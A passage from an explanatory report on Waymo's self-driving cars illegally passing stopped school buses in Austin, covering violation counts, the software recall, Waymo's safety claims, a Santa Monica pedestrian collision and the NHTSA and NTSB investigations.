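Koopman cites a rough estimate that Waymo's vehicles may have been ten times worse than human drivers around stopped school buses. That would fit a share of about one vehicle in 2,900.

Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo with human drivers by repeat violations. About 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo received 24 violations. The comparison overstates how often Waymo's cars break the rule, because the company is responsible for a whole fleet, which meets far more buses than any single driver does. But it does show how slowly Waymo corrected the problem. A driver who is fined can behave differently at the next bus, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses for months while the company looked for the causes.

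Waymo maintains that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the November update had made them safer than human drivers, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the claim in January in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give those rates. School Bus Fleet cites a survey that estimated drivers illegally passed school buses about 39.3 million times in one year.

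Waymo's best-known safety figure, which it gave to Fox 7 Austin, is that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. The figure measures harm in all kinds of driving, so a car could illegally pass a school bus every day without changing it, as long as the car didn't hit anyone.

Waymo also argues in the recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, and that none of the incidents led to a collision. But staying stopped for a school bus also protects children who step out from behind a vehicle too late for a moving car to stop. On 23 January 2026, in an incident that did not involve a school bus, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Shepardson reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to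 under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026).

At a Senate hearing in February, Peña said Waymo was evaluating each school bus incident and had already added some further fixes to its software, The Verge reports. The company was also working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions. It did not commit to keeping its cars away from school buses in the meantime.

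When NHTSA opened its query in November, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports the same claim. If true, this is encouraging, especially because the new school year had begun by then. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and a police officer who agrees that there was a violation, so illegal passes can go uncited.

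NHTSA closed its original evaluation when it opened the query. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB investigation was also still open in mid-November 2026, and Koopman expected its final report between January 2027 and January 2028.
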